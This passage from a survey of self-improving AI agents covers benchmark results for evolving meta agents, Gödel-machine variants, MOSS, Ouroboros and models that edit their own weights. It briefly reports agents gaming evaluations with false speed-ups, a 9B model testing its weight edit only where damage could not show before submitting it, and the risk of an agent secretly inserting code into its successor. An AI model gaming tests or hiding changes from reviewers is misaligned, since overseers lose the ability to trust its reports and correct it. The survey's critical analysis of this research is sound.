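The hyperagent team also tested directly whether new versions were better than old ones at improving agents. The test used a task that was not in the earlier runs, grading solutions to International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The grader gives each solution 0, 1, 6 or 7 points and is scored on how often it agrees with human experts.

The team took one evolved hyperagent from each of the five runs on paper review and robots, choosing those whose descendants had improved most. It then froze the meta agent and gave it 50 rounds to produce better task agents for grading. The measure, called improvement@50, is a simple difference:

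imp@50 = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

The team picked the best task agent using validation tasks separate from the test tasks. To find out which half of the hyperagent mattered, it also tried carrying over only the task agent or only the meta agent, with the original version of the other half.

| Carried over from earlier runs | Gain in each of five runs (points) | Median |
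|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0, 1, 0, 0, 13 | 0 |
| Task agent only | 56, 10, 0, 0, 19 | 10 |
| Meta agent only | 66, 63, 57, 55, 62 | 62 |
| Both | 63, 63, 60, 54, 63 | 63 |

The evolved meta agents were much better at improving a task agent in a domain they had never seen. Agents from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing in the same test. The evolved agents' result is the closest any of these systems comes to showing recursion in the strict sense, because the first and third rows of the table differ only in the meta agent.

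The size of the gain depends partly on whether a meta agent notices and fixes a formatting error. The starting graders again scored about zero because of their answer format, while guessing at random among the four grades would score about 25%. An evolved meta agent may also use more computing power in the same number of rounds by calling the model more often in each.

A longer test also weakens the case for compounding. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 rounds, the system reached 64.0% starting from the evolved hyperagents and 61.0% starting from the original one, a difference that could be due to chance. *Hyperagents* treats the small lead as meaningful because gains are harder to make at higher scores. It is equally possible that the original had caught up and that the evolved hyperagents mainly provided a faster start.

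The team also gave an evolved meta agent a working grader designed by people, which removed the formatting problem. After 200 rounds, the grader's accuracy had risen from 67% to 70% on the test tasks, and from 56.1% to 60.1% on the full benchmark, which includes the tasks used in the run. These gains of three or four points are probably a better guide than 62 points to how much an evolved meta agent can improve an agent that already works.

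### What the meta agents changed

Many of the changes to the meta agents added record-keeping. The agents wrote code to log every version's scores and created a memory file for conclusions and plans. In one entry, an agent noted that generation 55 was the most accurate reviewer but too harsh, that generation 64 was better balanced, and that the next version should combine them. The agents also added a check for lopsided answers. One reviewer had been accepting 99% of papers and was right only 49% of the time. After the check exposed this, accuracy rose to 63%.

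Another note recommended "structured processes, not attitude instructions". Telling the model to be rigorous had not worked reliably, so later versions had it fill in a checklist of weaknesses and then apply fixed rules. Practices like these could help with almost any task, which may be why they transferred. An engineer could have included most of them from the start.

In a side experiment, the hyperagents could also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, starting from random choice. In every run they wrote a version of a well-known method that favours options that have done well or have rarely been tried. The average score across paper review and robot tasks was 42.8% with random choice, 49.1% with the hyperagents' rules and 53.2% with the human-written rule. None of the differences was statistically significant, so there is no sign yet that the agents can beat people at this part of the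 procedure.

Progress levelled off within a few hundred rounds, and the hyperagent team says its results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The team suspects that the fixed tasks and tests caused the plateau. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) makes the more general point that improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. The article also reports a method for getting past this limit.

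### The Huxley-Gödel Machine and clades

The Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps a human-written procedure but chooses parents differently from the DGM, by pooling each agent's results with those of its descendants. Wang and colleagues call an agent and all its descendants a clade, a term from biology. They define an agent's clade-metaproductivity (CMP) as the score that the best member of its clade can be expected to reach by the end of the run:

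CMP(a) = E[ max U(a′), over all a′ in the clade of a ]

U is the share of tasks an agent solves, and E is the expected value. Nobody can know this number in the middle of a run, so the system estimates it from the tests so far:

estimated CMP(a) = tasks solved by the clade / tasks attempted by the clade

In the following invented family tree, A and B are children of the first agent. A has a child, A1, and a grandchild, A2. B has a child, B1, and a grandchild, B2.

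| Agent | Own result | Own score | Clade result | Estimated CMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 60% | 12 of 30 | 40% |
| A1 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| A2 | 3 of 10 | 30% | 3 of 10 | 30% |
| B | 4 of 10 | 40% | 23 of 40 | 58% |
| B1 | 5 of 10 | 50% | 19 of 30 | 63% |
| B2 | 14 of 20 | 70% | 14 of 20 | 70% |

A and B each have one child, so the DGM's formula makes A 2.7 times as likely as B to be the next parent. But A's descendants have become worse while B's have improved, so B has the higher clade estimate. B2 has the highest estimate, which is just its own score because it has no descendants yet.

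For each agent, the system draws a random number from a range around the estimate, then picks the agent with the highest draw rather than the highest estimate. The range is wide when the clade has had few tests. Early in a run, B would beat A in more than nine draws out of ten, and an agent with hardly any tests would still be picked occasionally.

The definition uses the best member of the clade, while the estimate is an average. The system narrows this gap by running more tests on agents that are doing well, as with B2's 20 tests in the example, so they count for more. Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew the true CMP could make the same choices as a Gödel machine if proofs used no resources, every self-modification used the same amount, and only the final agent mattered. The real system has only a rough estimate of CMP, so the proof explains the choice of measure but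 doesn't guarantee good results.

To test the measure, the team compared each agent's estimate with the best score that any of its descendants reached. An agent's own score, as the DGM and the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) use it, had a correlation of 0.27 to 0.44 with that best score. The clade estimate had a correlation of 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.63 on Polyglot. The team left out the branch containing the best descendant so that the estimate didn't include the result it was meant to predict. These correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without the weighting, the clade estimate's correlation on SWE-bench Verified was 0.51, slightly higher than SICA's 0.44.

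Clade scores are useful for finding promising branches, but a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the agents are good at modifying themselves. Descendants inherit their ancestor's tools, so a branch can do well because all its members share one good tool.

### Results at matched budgets

Wang and colleagues gave three systems the same starting agent, the same models and 800 tests. Each test was one agent attempting one task.

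| System | SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | Processor hours | Polyglot | Processor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine's lead over the DGM is about two tasks on each benchmark, which is within the noise, and it was measured on the same tasks that guided the search. The time saving is more convincing, though part of it comes from running many steps at once, which has nothing to do with clades. The system can also drop a weak version after a few failures, whereas the DGM tests each new version on a batch of tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's rule for creating versions allows about 55 of them in 800 tests.

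In a longer run of 8,000 tests on all of SWE-bench Verified, the score rose from 53.2% to 61.4%. The best agent then solved 40.1% of the 207 SWE-bench Lite tasks that don't appear in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 34.8% for the starting agent. About two thirds of the gain therefore carried over to unseen tasks. SWE-agent, a scaffold designed by people, solved 39.6% with the same model, one task fewer than the best agent.

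The model's weights, the tests and the rules for searching the family tree stayed fixed. Some edits still affected how the agents improved themselves. One agent changed its code to make several rounds of modifications each time the system prompted it for one.

### The Mendel Gödel Machine

The Huxley-Gödel Machine is better at choosing which agent to edit, but the editor still sees only one failed task at a time. That is little to go on, which may be why Rong He found so little connection between the DGM's edits and the failures behind them. The *Mendel Gödel Machine*, from August 2026, keeps the search method of the Huxley-Gödel Machine and gives the editor comparisons to work from. It has three kinds of edit, with names from biology:

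- **Clonal mutation** uses the log of one failed task, as earlier systems did.
- **Reaction-norm mutation** uses logs of the same agent on two tasks, at least one of which it failed, to look for a recurring weakness.
- **Cross-lineage hybridization** uses logs of two agents from different branches on the same task. If one of them solved it, the other tries to adopt what worked, without copying the code.

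The comparisons need no extra tests because they use logs from tests the system has run anyway. The system also tends to choose tasks that some agent has already failed, so different branches have more tasks in common.

An invented example shows why comparing failures might help. Suppose a task needs four parts of the scaffold to work, and the agent fails it because one part is faulty. An editor that picks one of the four at random, and repairs a faulty part half the time, has a 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8 chance of fixing the problem. Now suppose the agent fails a second task that shares only one of those parts with the first. If the two failures have the same cause, that part must be at fault, and the chance rises to 1/2. The team proves a general version of this in a simplified model. The argument depends on the failures having a common cause, and comparing two unrelated failures could lead the editor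 to the wrong part.

In the main experiment, the Huxley and Mendel systems each had 200 tests and made 24 new versions, using the open-weights model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. For the last two rows of the table, the team took the agents that had evolved on Polyglot and tested them, unchanged, on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
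| SWE-bench Verified (60 tasks) | 68.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% |
| Polyglot (small set) | 50.8% | 77.9% | 93.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro (held-out) | 16.7% | 13.3% | 26.7% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (held-out) | 41.7% | 43.3% | 55.0% |

The two agents differed most on held-out benchmarks. The Huxley agent had gained 27 points on Polyglot, but almost none of this gain carried over to them, while the Mendel agent improved by 10 and 13 points. The Mendel agent's scaffolds also worked with other models. The one that evolved on SWE-bench Verified raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score on those tasks from 45.0% to 75.0%, while the Huxley scaffold raised it to 70.0%.

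The team had the resources for only a few independent runs, and its figures suggest that chance affects the scores. The system scored 79.7% on Polyglot without reaction-norm mutation and 74.6% without hybridization. The Huxley system, which has neither kind of edit, scored 77.9%, higher than the version without hybridization. Either reaction-norm mutation does not help without hybridization, or two similar runs can easily differ by several points. The agents could not change the three kinds of edit, the rules for choosing between them, the tests or the model.

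### AIDE², an agent that rewrites a research agent

In July 2026, the start-up Weco announced AIDE², which it describes in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026). The system has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve code that a computer can score. According to Noqta, this agent drafts, debugs and refines solutions to problems in machine learning, algorithm design and scaffold building. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's code to try to make it a more efficient researcher.

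The research agent uses public scores to guide its work, but its grade comes from private, held-out scores. This makes it harder for a version to succeed by exploiting the public tests. *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (卡皮巴拉在硅谷, 2026), a Chinese-language overview of the field, lists false speed-ups among the problems AIDE² ran into, so the precaution was worthwhile. The private scores are still not a fully independent test, because they are also used to judge new versions.

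AIDE² made 100 rewrites in eight days, according to icompaas. Noqta reports that the result beat a scaffold experts had tuned by hand for two years. Weco claims only that the system has reached the first level of a different scale from the five-level one above. To reach that level, a system must improve itself more efficiently than people could improve it, over many steps and on several benchmarks. People still set the goals, the tests and the budget.

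Robeyns and colleagues would not call AIDE² self-improving, because one agent improves another, as in ADAS. But AIDE² is closer to self-improvement than ADAS is, because some of its research agent's tasks involve building scaffolds, which is also the outer agent's job. An improved research agent could therefore replace the outer agent and might do the job better.

Weco put an evolved version of its agent, AIDE47, in charge of the outer loop and found that it was "not asymptotically better", meaning it did not achieve more in the long run. By that measure, becoming better at research had not made the agent better at improving research agents. The finding does not rule out faster progress early on, when the evolved hyperagents had their clearest advantage.

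## Agents that rewrite their own code while in use

The Darwin Gödel Machine and its successors rewrote their own code in laboratory runs, where a bad version wasted only the money spent on testing it. An agent that changes while people are using it has no fixed benchmark, because its users bring whatever work they have. Those users depend on the running version, which may hold months of their conversations and settings, so a harmful change affects them as soon as the new version starts.

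Even a change that people have reviewed can make an agent worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, in March and April 2026 to three changes. One was meant to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug made it do so on every later turn, so the agent kept losing the record of its reasons for what it was doing. Human and automated reviews, several kinds of tests, and employees' own use of the tool all failed to catch the bug, which Anthropic fixed after 15 days. Another change told the model to keep its answers short. Tests before the release showed no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop in performance.

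### MOSS and faults that prompts can't reach

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for changing agents that are already in use. The researchers tried it on OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people talk to through Slack, Discord and other channels.

Many assistants that improve during use edit only text, such as prompts, saved notes and skill documents. Cai and colleagues argue that these edits cannot fix some faults, because ordinary code determines many of an assistant's actions without calling the model. For example, if the code sends a correct reply to the wrong channel, a new instruction to the model will not help, because the model does not control where the reply goes. The same is true when the code runs steps in the wrong order or corrupts the record of a conversation. Cai and colleagues add that a code fix takes effect every time, while a written instruction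 works only if the model follows it.

The argument is convincing for faults like the misdirected reply. How much it matters depends on how common such faults are, and Cai and colleagues expect them to become more common as scaffolds become more complex.

MOSS gathers evidence in two ways. It regularly scans recent conversations for passages where the assistant did poorly, and users can flag a bad answer in the chat. It collects these passages into a batch, by default up to eight from one conversation, and then works through seven stages:

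1. **Locate:** Look for the cause of the failures.
2. **Plan:** Decide which files to change and how.
3. **Plan review:** Approve the plan or send it back.
4. **Implement:** Write the code.
5. **Code review:** Compare the code with the plan, and approve or reject it.
6. **Evaluate:** Score the new version's attempts at the failed tasks.
7. **Verdict:** Accept the version, try again, or conclude that the model or the scaffold's design can't support a fix.

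Before the evaluation, MOSS builds the new version and runs isolated copies of it, which attempt each failed task several times. MOSS controls the order of the stages, and an external coding agent, such as Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, does the work in each one. The edits change OpenClaw's code, so they don't make the coding agent any better at making the next edit.

MOSS installs the new version only after the user approves it, and keeps the user's conversations, memory and settings. It then checks for up to 90 seconds whether the assistant is running and responding, and restores the last working version unless three checks in a row succeed. This protects users from a version that crashes, but it would not have caught the Claude Code bug, which affected only sessions that had been idle for an hour.

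### What MOSS achieved

To measure the effect, Cai and colleagues replaced real complaints with four benchmark tasks and had the system approve the change automatically. The tasks were two office jobs, each in Chinese and English. The assistant had to find support tickets that had broken a service agreement in one job, and trace why orders to restock a warehouse were failing in the other. The model, DeepSeek V3.2, often put several lookups into one command and then lost or mixed up some of the results. MOSS added 177 lines of code, which blocked this type of command and attached a hint to results that covered several items.

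| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Service agreement, Chinese | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Service agreement, English | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Restocking, Chinese | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| Restocking, English | 0.21 | 0.90 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.61 |

Each score is the average of three attempts, and 0.75 is a pass. Only the English restocking task reached that level, and it accounted for almost half of the total gain. MOSS used the same four tasks to find the fault and to test the fix, so the result shows that MOSS could repair a problem it had been given, but not whether the assistant got better or worse at other work.

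The experiment also does little to support the argument for editing code. The block on bundled commands works whatever the model does, but the hint is text that works only if the model follows it. A prompt telling the assistant to look up one item at a time might have achieved part of the same gain.

### Ouroboros and the deployment called Hope

Ouroboros, from August 2026, edits its own scaffold and uses the edited version for its next task. It makes each change as a commit, a recorded edit that people can inspect and undo (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, *Ouroboros*, 2026). The system first runs automatic checks and takes a digital fingerprint of the proposed edit. Several AI models then review the edit. If the fingerprint has changed by the end of the review, the system cancels the commit, so the agent can't get one edit approved and install another.

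The agent changes itself in two modes. In "free evolution", the agent's task is to improve itself. It inspects its own program, picks a change and makes it, and can then schedule another round. In "experience-driven" evolution, the agent encounters a fault during ordinary work and decides whether to fix it.

Hope is an Ouroboros agent that has been running since February 2026. By 6 August, after 161 days, it had dealt with about 3,600 people through channels that included web chat, voice calls and email. Users can report faults and suggest features, but Hope decides what to change. When people noticed that it sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the cause and added a check for duplicates. Hope itself found that its reviews of its own code kept failing because it was giving the reviewing model too much text, so it wrote a new method for selecting the most important files.

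Hope's repository recorded 1,085 self-modification commits in the 161 days, almost seven a day, and the agent wrote 94.2% of them. The models cost $110,600, or about $690 a day. Reviewers recently blocked 63.5% of the agent's attempts to edit itself. At that rate, the 1,522 attempts on record would have produced only about 560 commits, so either the reviewers blocked a smaller share earlier or some commits didn't go through this review.

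A high rejection rate suggests that the review has an effect, although Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewing models may share the agent's blind spots. They also report that Hope never resisted shutdown. None of the figures shows whether Hope did its work better in August than in February.

### How much came from the scaffold

Ouroboros also has benchmark scores, but they come from frozen versions with self-modification switched off. Hope was a separate, related version that kept changing.

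| Benchmark | Ouroboros | Closest rival or best baseline | Same model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (work in a terminal) | 86.7% | Claude Code, 83.8% | No |
| OSWorld-Verified (using a desktop computer) | 90.7% | Intelligence-Indeed, 90.2% | Not stated |
| CL-Bench (learning over a series of tasks) | 0.230 | Model with its history in the prompt, 0.196 | Yes |
| SWE-bench Pro (software repair) | 58.2% | Codex, 59.4% | Yes |
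| GAIA (research questions) | 78.2% | Claude Code, 78.8% | Yes |

Ouroboros's Terminal-Bench score was the best reported at the time, 2.9 points above Claude Code's. Either the scaffold or the model could explain the difference, because Ouroboros used Claude Opus 5 and Claude Code used Claude Fable 5. The difference could also be chance, since its standard error is about 2.4 points with 445 attempts each.

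The comparisons that used the same model are more informative. On SWE-bench Pro and GAIA, Ouroboros did about as well as scaffolds from OpenAI and Anthropic. It had a clear lead only on CL-Bench, where it could save notes between questions, so its memory probably helped. These results suggest that a scaffold an agent helped develop could match leading commercial ones. But Razzhigaev and colleagues didn't compare Ouroboros before and after its self-modifications, so it's unclear how much of its performance came from them.

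### Live-SWE-agent and changes that end with the task

Live-SWE-agent makes changes to help with one task and then discards them. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) built it from a scaffold of about 100 lines that could only run terminal commands. They added instructions for writing new tools as small scripts, and a reminder after each step to consider whether a new tool would help.

Many of the tools were simple. A standard command for replacing text reports success even when it can't find the text, so an agent can wrongly treat an unchanged file as fixed. The agent wrote an editing tool that gives a warning instead. For a library-catalogue project, it wrote a script to display records stored in a specialised format.

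Building tools raised the scores of all four models that the team tested on the full SWE-bench Verified benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 70.6% to 75.4%, and GPT-5 from 65.0% to 68.4%. In a smaller experiment with 50 tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% without new tools, 64% with the instructions alone, and 76% with the reminders as well. The reminders only raised the number of tools from 2.9 to 3.3 per task, so they may have helped partly by making the agent stop and think. A much weaker model, GPT-5-Nano, fell from 44% to 14% on the same tasks because it often got stuck in a loop.

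The tools don't outlast the task, so this isn't self-modification by the earlier definition. A bad tool can spoil only the task it was made for, and the agent can't build on good tools from earlier tasks. Xia and colleagues suggest saving useful tools for later, which would take very little extra code and would make this self-modification.

The definition depends on where a task ends, though. An agent that spends a month on one project could rebuild most of its tools, and its users would face many of the same risks as they would from a permanent change. For safety, how long a change lasts and how much work it affects probably matter more than whether the agent deletes it afterwards.

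### Coding tools that write their next version

Commercial coding agents now write much of their own code, but people decide what to release. In June 2026, the head of Claude Code, Boris Cherny, said that the tool was fully writing itself and doing its own security review, as Goldman reported in *Anthropic’s Boris Cherny, creator of Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added across the company in May 2026, with engineers directing and reviewing the work. By October, Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026).

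These percentages don't show who chose the changes. An engineer could decide on every feature and have the agent write all the code. That would be level 2 on the five-level scale, where the agent suggests changes and people check and apply them. Cherny describes a little more autonomy than that, since Claude Code had also begun to look through GitHub and X for ideas about what to build next, and had often acted on some of them by the time Cherny woke up.

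People are also doing less of the checking. The Claude Code team tries to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverts (changes it has to undo), according to Osmani, Lunt and Wang's *How the Claude Code team does code review* (2026). Automated checks and AI reviewers examine the code, and whether a person must approve it depends on the risk, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026). One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight.

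The results so far look good. Human Coders News' *Comment l'équipe Claude Code revoit un code écrit à 90 % par Claude* (2026) reports that accepted changes more than doubled between June and September, while the share that the team reverted fell by over 40%. The total number reverted may still have risen. If accepted changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40%, reverts would have risen by 20% (2 × 0.6 = 1.2).

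A low revert rate may also mean that faults went unnoticed. Anthropic estimated that automated review of every change would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Better models may catch more. When Anthropic later gave its reviewer the change that had caused the forgetting bug, along with the related code, the reviewer found the bug when running on Claude Opus 4.7 but not on the older Opus 4.6.

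### A coding agent that implemented itself

In *The Coding Agent Bootstrap* (2026), the software researcher Martin Monperrus describes a small experiment in which people wrote none of the code. A language model first wrote a 926-word specification for a coding agent, and Claude Code turned it into a working Python program that needed no corrections. Monperrus then gave the new agent the same specification, and it wrote another working version of itself.

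Programmers have long done something similar with compilers, the programs that translate code into a form that a computer can run. A compiler that can compile its own source code is called self-hosting. Monperrus writes the two steps as:

a₀ = F(s, Claude Code)

a₁ = F(s, a₀)

Here s is the specification, and F is the process by which an agent implements it. Monperrus treats a₀ and a₁ as equivalent because both satisfy s, and concludes that later generations would too. The experiment covers only one step of that series, and two programs that satisfy the same short specification can still differ in everything it leaves out.

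The agent reproduced only its scaffold, without trying to improve it, and the model that wrote the code stayed the same. A capable model can write a simple coding agent from a page or two of instructions, so the result may reveal more about the model than about the agent.

Monperrus suggests that people could review such an agent by checking its specification, and treat the code as disposable. But Monperrus also recalls the computer scientist Ken Thompson's 1984 warning that someone could alter a compiler to secretly insert malicious code into every later version of itself, even though the source code looked clean. A coding agent could likewise add something to its successor that the specification doesn't mention, and a person who read only the specification wouldn't see it.

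## Language models that change their own weights

The Darwin Gödel Machine, MOSS and Ouroboros all edit the program around a model but not the model's weights. Changing the weights could give a model knowledge or habits that no prompt would, but doing so makes the result harder to inspect.

An engineer can read an edit to a program line by line and often predict its effect. A model with 27 billion weights is a list of 27 billion numbers with no names or comments. Each number can affect many unrelated answers, and a training run may change a great many of them slightly. Comparing the old and new weights shows which numbers changed, but not how the model's behavior will change. *Weight Space Representation Learning with Neural Fields* (Yang, Salzmann and Süsstrunk, 2025) says that weights have traditionally been viewed as byproducts of training that are hard to interpret.

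AI models can give limited help with reading weights. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* by Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra looked at the 17,253 weights of a small network and correctly named the video game the network played. Honnibal (2026) points out in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading* that for a network with 7.2 million weights, Astra used Python programs instead of reading the numbers. Maier (2026) adds in *Weight-Space Programming* that some of the experiments rest on only three or four correct answers to toy problems.

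In a larger test, *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) planted two or three faults in each of 42 trained networks, then gave AI agents 25 minutes to improve each network without mentioning the faults. The best agent recovered 80% of the lost performance on average, while most recovered between 10% and 38%. Agents usually found the faults but often undid correct repairs that hadn't yet raised the score. More time helped a good deal, with Gemini 4 Neon recovering 83% in two hours, up from 25%. But the largest network had only 230 million weights, less than a hundredth of 27 billion, and every fault lowered a score that the agents were trying to raise. A change that altered a model's behaviour without lowering any test score would be harder to find.

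### One session, step by step

*Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest case of a model changing itself. The researchers gave Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weights model with 27 billion weights, tools to edit a copy of itself. The model could run Python code on the copy's weights up to 200 times. It could also run the copy up to 20 times, either to answer a batch of practice problems or to inspect the copy's hidden states, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. The software blocked gradients, the calculations that ordinary training uses to adjust weights, and it blocked edits to a few parts of the model, such as the output layer.

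The model's instructions were to look first at its wrong and unfinished answers, find the parts of the network responsible, and keep an edit only if it helped on problems not used to choose it. One of its tools could weaken a chosen pattern in a layer's output.

In one session, each answer could be at most 4,096 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). The session went as follows:

1. **Diagnosis:** The model received its graded answers to 256 competition mathematics problems. It had run out of tokens on 80.5% of them, but 96% of its finished answers were correct. It concluded that "my reasoning is sound but I'm too verbose".
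2. **Comparison:** It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers. They differed most in the late layers.
3. **Failed edits:** It tried to weaken this difference in layers 56 and 48, out of 64. In one test, the edit corrected one answer and spoiled six, so the model dropped this approach.
4. **A new guess:** It suspected that the wordiness began earlier in the network, and tried a small edit at layer 8.
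5. **The final edit:** It averaged the layer-8 hidden states of 20 finished answers and of 20 unfinished ones. It then weakened the difference between the two averages by 5% in the two matrices (tables of weights) through which layer 8 produces its output.
6. **Testing:** In three tests, the edit corrected 4, 6 and 14 answers and spoiled 2, 5 and 4. The model submitted it.

The final edit replaced each matrix W with

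W − 0.05 × u uᵀ W

where u is a list of numbers that gives the direction from the average finished state to the average unfinished one, scaled to length 1. The effect is to shrink the part of the layer's output that points along u by 5% and leave the rest alone. If the output had only two numbers, (10, 4), and u pointed along the first, the edit would change the output to (9.5, 4). The real output has thousands of numbers.

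Accuracy rose from 22.4% to 29.6% on the 39 practice problems in the three tests. It rose only from 57.2% to 58.3% on 490 problems that the model had never seen, with a limit of 16,384 tokens. The model had used the practice problems to find the edit, which would inflate the first result. The longer limit also left fewer unfinished answers for the edit to fix.

### Eight separate attempts

Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with a changed procedure. The model could now compare up to four edits in one run, and the software checked the edit the model chose on 256 reserved practice problems before the model decided whether to submit it.

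| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems (points) | Gain on 490 unseen problems (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised one setting by 3.0 in 7 layers | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Changed one direction in layer 63 | 6.6 | 4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | – | – |
| 5 | Changed how fast layer 62 forgets | 0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Changed how fast 9 layers forget | 0.2 | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Raised one setting by 0.5 in 48 layers | 2.5 | 6.6 |

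The best edit raised accuracy on the unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. The 95% interval for the gain is 5.0 to 8.1 percentage points, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance.

Every session started from the original weights, so session 8 did not build on session 2, and each submitted edit replaced the one before. The paper presents the sessions as a series in which the model's accuracy only rises, but the three edits happened to arrive in order from worst to best, which would occur one time in six if the order were random. If session 2 had come last, accuracy would have dropped from 63.8% to 61.3%.

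The check on reserved problems also predicted the size of the gain poorly. Sessions 1 and 8 both gained 2.5 points on it, and choosing the best edit by this check would have meant picking session 2. This may be partly because the check used the shorter token limit.

### A new ability or one fault removed

The edit from session 8 added 0.5 to a number called the time-step bias in all 48 of the model's linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text so far. According to the model's explanation, the edit makes these layers forget older material faster, so that long reasoning gets stuck less often.

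Fan and colleagues report how many answers to the unseen problems ran out of tokens, so readers can calculate how often the finished answers were right.

| Version | Ran out of tokens | Correct, out of all answers | Correct, out of finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33.6% | 57.2% | 86% |
| Session 2 | 28.8% | 61.3% | 86% |
| Session 8 | 26.1% | 63.8% | 86% |

The edited model finished more answers, but the share of finished answers that were correct stayed at about 86% (last column). The edit seems to have removed one recurring fault rather than added a new ability. However, the extra problems it finished were probably harder than average, so its reasoning could still have improved slightly.

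The original model sometimes failed to stop. On one problem it repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the length limit, while the edited version gave the right answer. But only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, and most of its unfinished answers were just too long. A higher limit might have let it finish many of these, using more computation per answer.

A similar argument arose over an edit that GPT-6 Astra made to Qwen3.5-0.8B, a much smaller model that was prone to loops. Takehi and colleagues report that Astra changed 0.016% of the smaller model's weights and raised that model's score on the MATH-500 benchmark from 7.9% to 48.1%. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the edit was equivalent to a form of activation steering, a known technique that pushes a network's hidden states in a chosen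 direction. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that several of the 27B model's edits also use a known method. Their work is new in that the model chose the direction, layer and strength itself.

They also argue that people can read such edits and take them back "like a commit". This edit fits on one line, "add 0.5 in 48 layers", and is as easy to undo as a change to a scaffold. But it is much harder to judge by reading, because a reviewer can't see from that line what else the model will do differently. Faster forgetting might hurt performance on a long document where an early detail matters, and the edit was tested only on mathematics.

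### Repairing a damaged copy

In a second experiment, Fan and colleagues deliberately damaged a copy of the model so that they would know what a successful edit had to fix. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with random numbers that had 200 times the spread of the normal weights. The damaged copy solved none of 200 test problems. They then asked the undamaged model to repair the copy and told it only that some values were corrupted.

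After several failed attempts, the model compared the largest weight in each matrix it examined with the median weight. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no more than about 162 in any other. The model then capped every weight at 15 times the median in the damaged matrix and in 19 others it also suspected.

| Version | Text mathematics | Image tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged model | 58.5% | 84.3% |
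| Damaged copy | 0% | 7.3% |
| Repaired copy | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The repair recovered 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks, but only 56% on the text problems. The model had tested it only on text, so the improvement on images suggests that the repair addressed the fault itself and not just the practice problems. It didn't restore the original weights, which the model never read. The capped values in the damaged rows were still essentially random, only much smaller.

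The researchers also tried the two parts of the repair separately. Capping only the damaged matrix brought accuracy on the text problems to 55.0%, almost as high as the undamaged model's. When they capped only the other 19, the copy solved one problem out of 200. The model had found the right matrix, but its unnecessary changes to the others lowered accuracy by 22 points.

This fault was unusually easy to spot because the added noise left weights far outside the normal range. Noise at 20 or 60 times the normal spread had barely affected the model, so the team chose a level strong enough to affect it. Many real faults, such as a tendency to ramble, have no such obvious marker.

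### What happened with smaller models

Fan and colleagues gave the same tasks to three smaller models from the same family:

- **2 billion weights:** Ninety percent of its code failed when it tried to edit itself. It described itself as having no actual weights to change, and made no edit.
- **4 billion:** It added random noise and made other guesses. The edited version solved nothing in any of 17 tests, but the model kept adding changes and withdrew them only at the end.
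- **9 billion:** It also added noise, and tested the result only on problems it already got wrong, where no harm could show. It submitted the edit, and its accuracy on unseen problems fell from 47.5% to zero.

None of the three smaller models could repair a damaged copy of itself either. The paper concludes that the ability to rewrite one's own weights emerges with scale. The repair task supports this fairly well, because all four sizes worked under the same conditions and only the largest succeeded. The evidence on undamaged weights is weaker. Each smaller model had one complete session, with the 16,384-token limit, and the 27B model also withdrew its edit under that limit. It succeeded only in sessions with the shorter limit, where each test took less time and it could run more tests.

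The 9B model's result also shows the risk of letting a model decide when its own edit is ready. Testing the edited model on a few ordinary problems would have revealed the damage immediately.

### SEAL, a model that writes its own training material

Most systems that change their own weights do so through training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, SEAL (Self-Adapting LLMs). In SEAL, a model writes training material and a fixed program trains the model on it.

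In the main experiment, the model reads a passage and lists facts that follow from it. A training program fine-tunes the model on the passage and the list. The model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. An outer loop repeats this with several lists for each passage, picks the list that led to the best answers, and trains the model to write more lists like it.

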